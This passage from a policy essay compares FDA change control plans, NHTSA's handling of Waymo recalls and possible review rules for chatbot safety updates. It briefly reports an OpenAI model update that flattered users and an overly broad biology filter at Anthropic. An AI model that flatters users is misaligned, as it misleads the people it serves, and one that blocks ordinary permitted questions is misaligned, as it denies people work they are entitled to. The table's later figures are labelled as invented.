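In February 2020 the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, one of the first AI devices to have such a plan. It helps people without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart by telling them how to move the probe and when the image is good enough. In a trial that Narang and colleagues published in 2021, eight nurses with no experience of heart ultrasound each used it on 30 patients. Cardiologists then judged whether the images were good enough to assess particular features of the heart.

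Suppose the manufacturer retrains the software because the right side of the heart is harder to capture. The table shows two of the trial's results, then invented limits and invented results for a new version, also tested on 240 patients.

| Images good enough to judge | Original trial | Limit in the plan (invented) | New version (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the left ventricle | 98.8% | At least 97% | 95.8% |
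| Size of the right ventricle | 92.5% | At least 92% | 95.0% |

The new version does better on the feature the manufacturer wanted to improve, but it fails on seven more patients than the old one for the left ventricle. That takes it below the limit, so the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. An average of the two results would have hidden most of this decline, falling only from 95.6% to 95.4%. The seven extra failures could be partly bad luck, so the plan should set the size of the test in advance to prevent the manufacturer from repeating it until a version passes.

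These limits are possible because the device performs one task and cardiologists broadly agree on what a usable image looks like. The test still can't cover every patient or hospital, so the manufacturer also has to monitor the new version's performance in use and report serious problems to the FDA.

### When a fix is urgent

Prior approval leaves people using a device with a known fault while the regulator reviews the fix. The FDA aims to decide on its most common type of device application within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for answers from the manufacturer. OpenAI finished withdrawing its flattering model five days after starting the release. If it had needed permission to withdraw the model, many more people might have talked to it.

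The FDA generally requires no new application for a software change that only strengthens security or returns the device to its cleared specification. If the correction reduces a risk to health, the manufacturer must report it within 10 working days. Under similar rules, a company could fix a browser's memory bug or restore an earlier version of GPT-4o at once. A retrained model that behaves in a new way would have to wait for review, unless an existing plan covered it.

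NHTSA's system is faster because it has no approval step. Waymo began installing its school bus fix five weeks before it filed the recall. But no regulator had tested the fix before it reached the road, and a year later NHTSA was asking whether it was adequate.

When Waymo has no fix ready, it limits where its cars can go. After it found that cars might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads, it tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps. Every affected car had these changes by 20 April 2026, while the permanent remedy was still in development, according to NHTSA's recall letter. A restriction is much easier to get right than a change in driving behaviour, because a car that stays off a flooded road doesn't have to recognise the water. The freeway recalls suggest that deciding when to lift a restriction is harder than imposing it.

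Chatbot developers can do something similar, as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5 with a biology filter that was too broad. A regulator could let developers add restrictions immediately but review the evidence before letting them loosen any. This would suit a filter on weapons questions better than a companion app, since an overnight restriction distressed Replika's users.

### What a plan for a chatbot could cover

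The safety classifier is the part of a chatbot most like a medical device, because it has a defined task and its developer can count its errors. Under a change control plan, Anthropic would have committed to limits on both missed dangers and false alarms before retraining Fable 5's biology filter.

Answers to people in distress are a harder case. Even the clinicians who rated OpenAI's answers often disagreed, so whether an update passed could depend on who graded it. A plan could name the graders and set the test conversations in advance. It would also need a limit on how often the model treats ordinary sadness as an emergency.

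There is no agreed measure of a chatbot's personality, and a poor measure can do harm. If OpenAI had written a plan in early 2025 that used users' approval as the performance requirement, the flattering update would have passed.

The FDA's rule about intended use is also hard to apply to a general chatbot. Retraining can cause a chatbot to give bad advice on an unrelated subject such as business, which isn't a risk with an ultrasound guide. A plan for changing a chatbot's weights would therefore need tests on many subjects that the developer didn't intend to change. A plan for a separate classifier could be much shorter. Either plan would specify in advance which changes need a new review, a decision that the EU's and California's laws on modified models leave largely to the developer.

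Checking a fix after release would be harder for chatbots than for cars. Austin's school district had its own reason to count violations, and NHTSA can require Tesla to hand over crash and mileage data. Chatbot conversations are private, and the best figures on how OpenAI's distress update performed in real use came from OpenAI. Before a safety update, a regulator could ask the developer to state which harm it expects to reduce and by how much. The developer would then report how many cases it found before and after the update, and how many conversations it checked. An auditor could independently grade a sample of those conversations.
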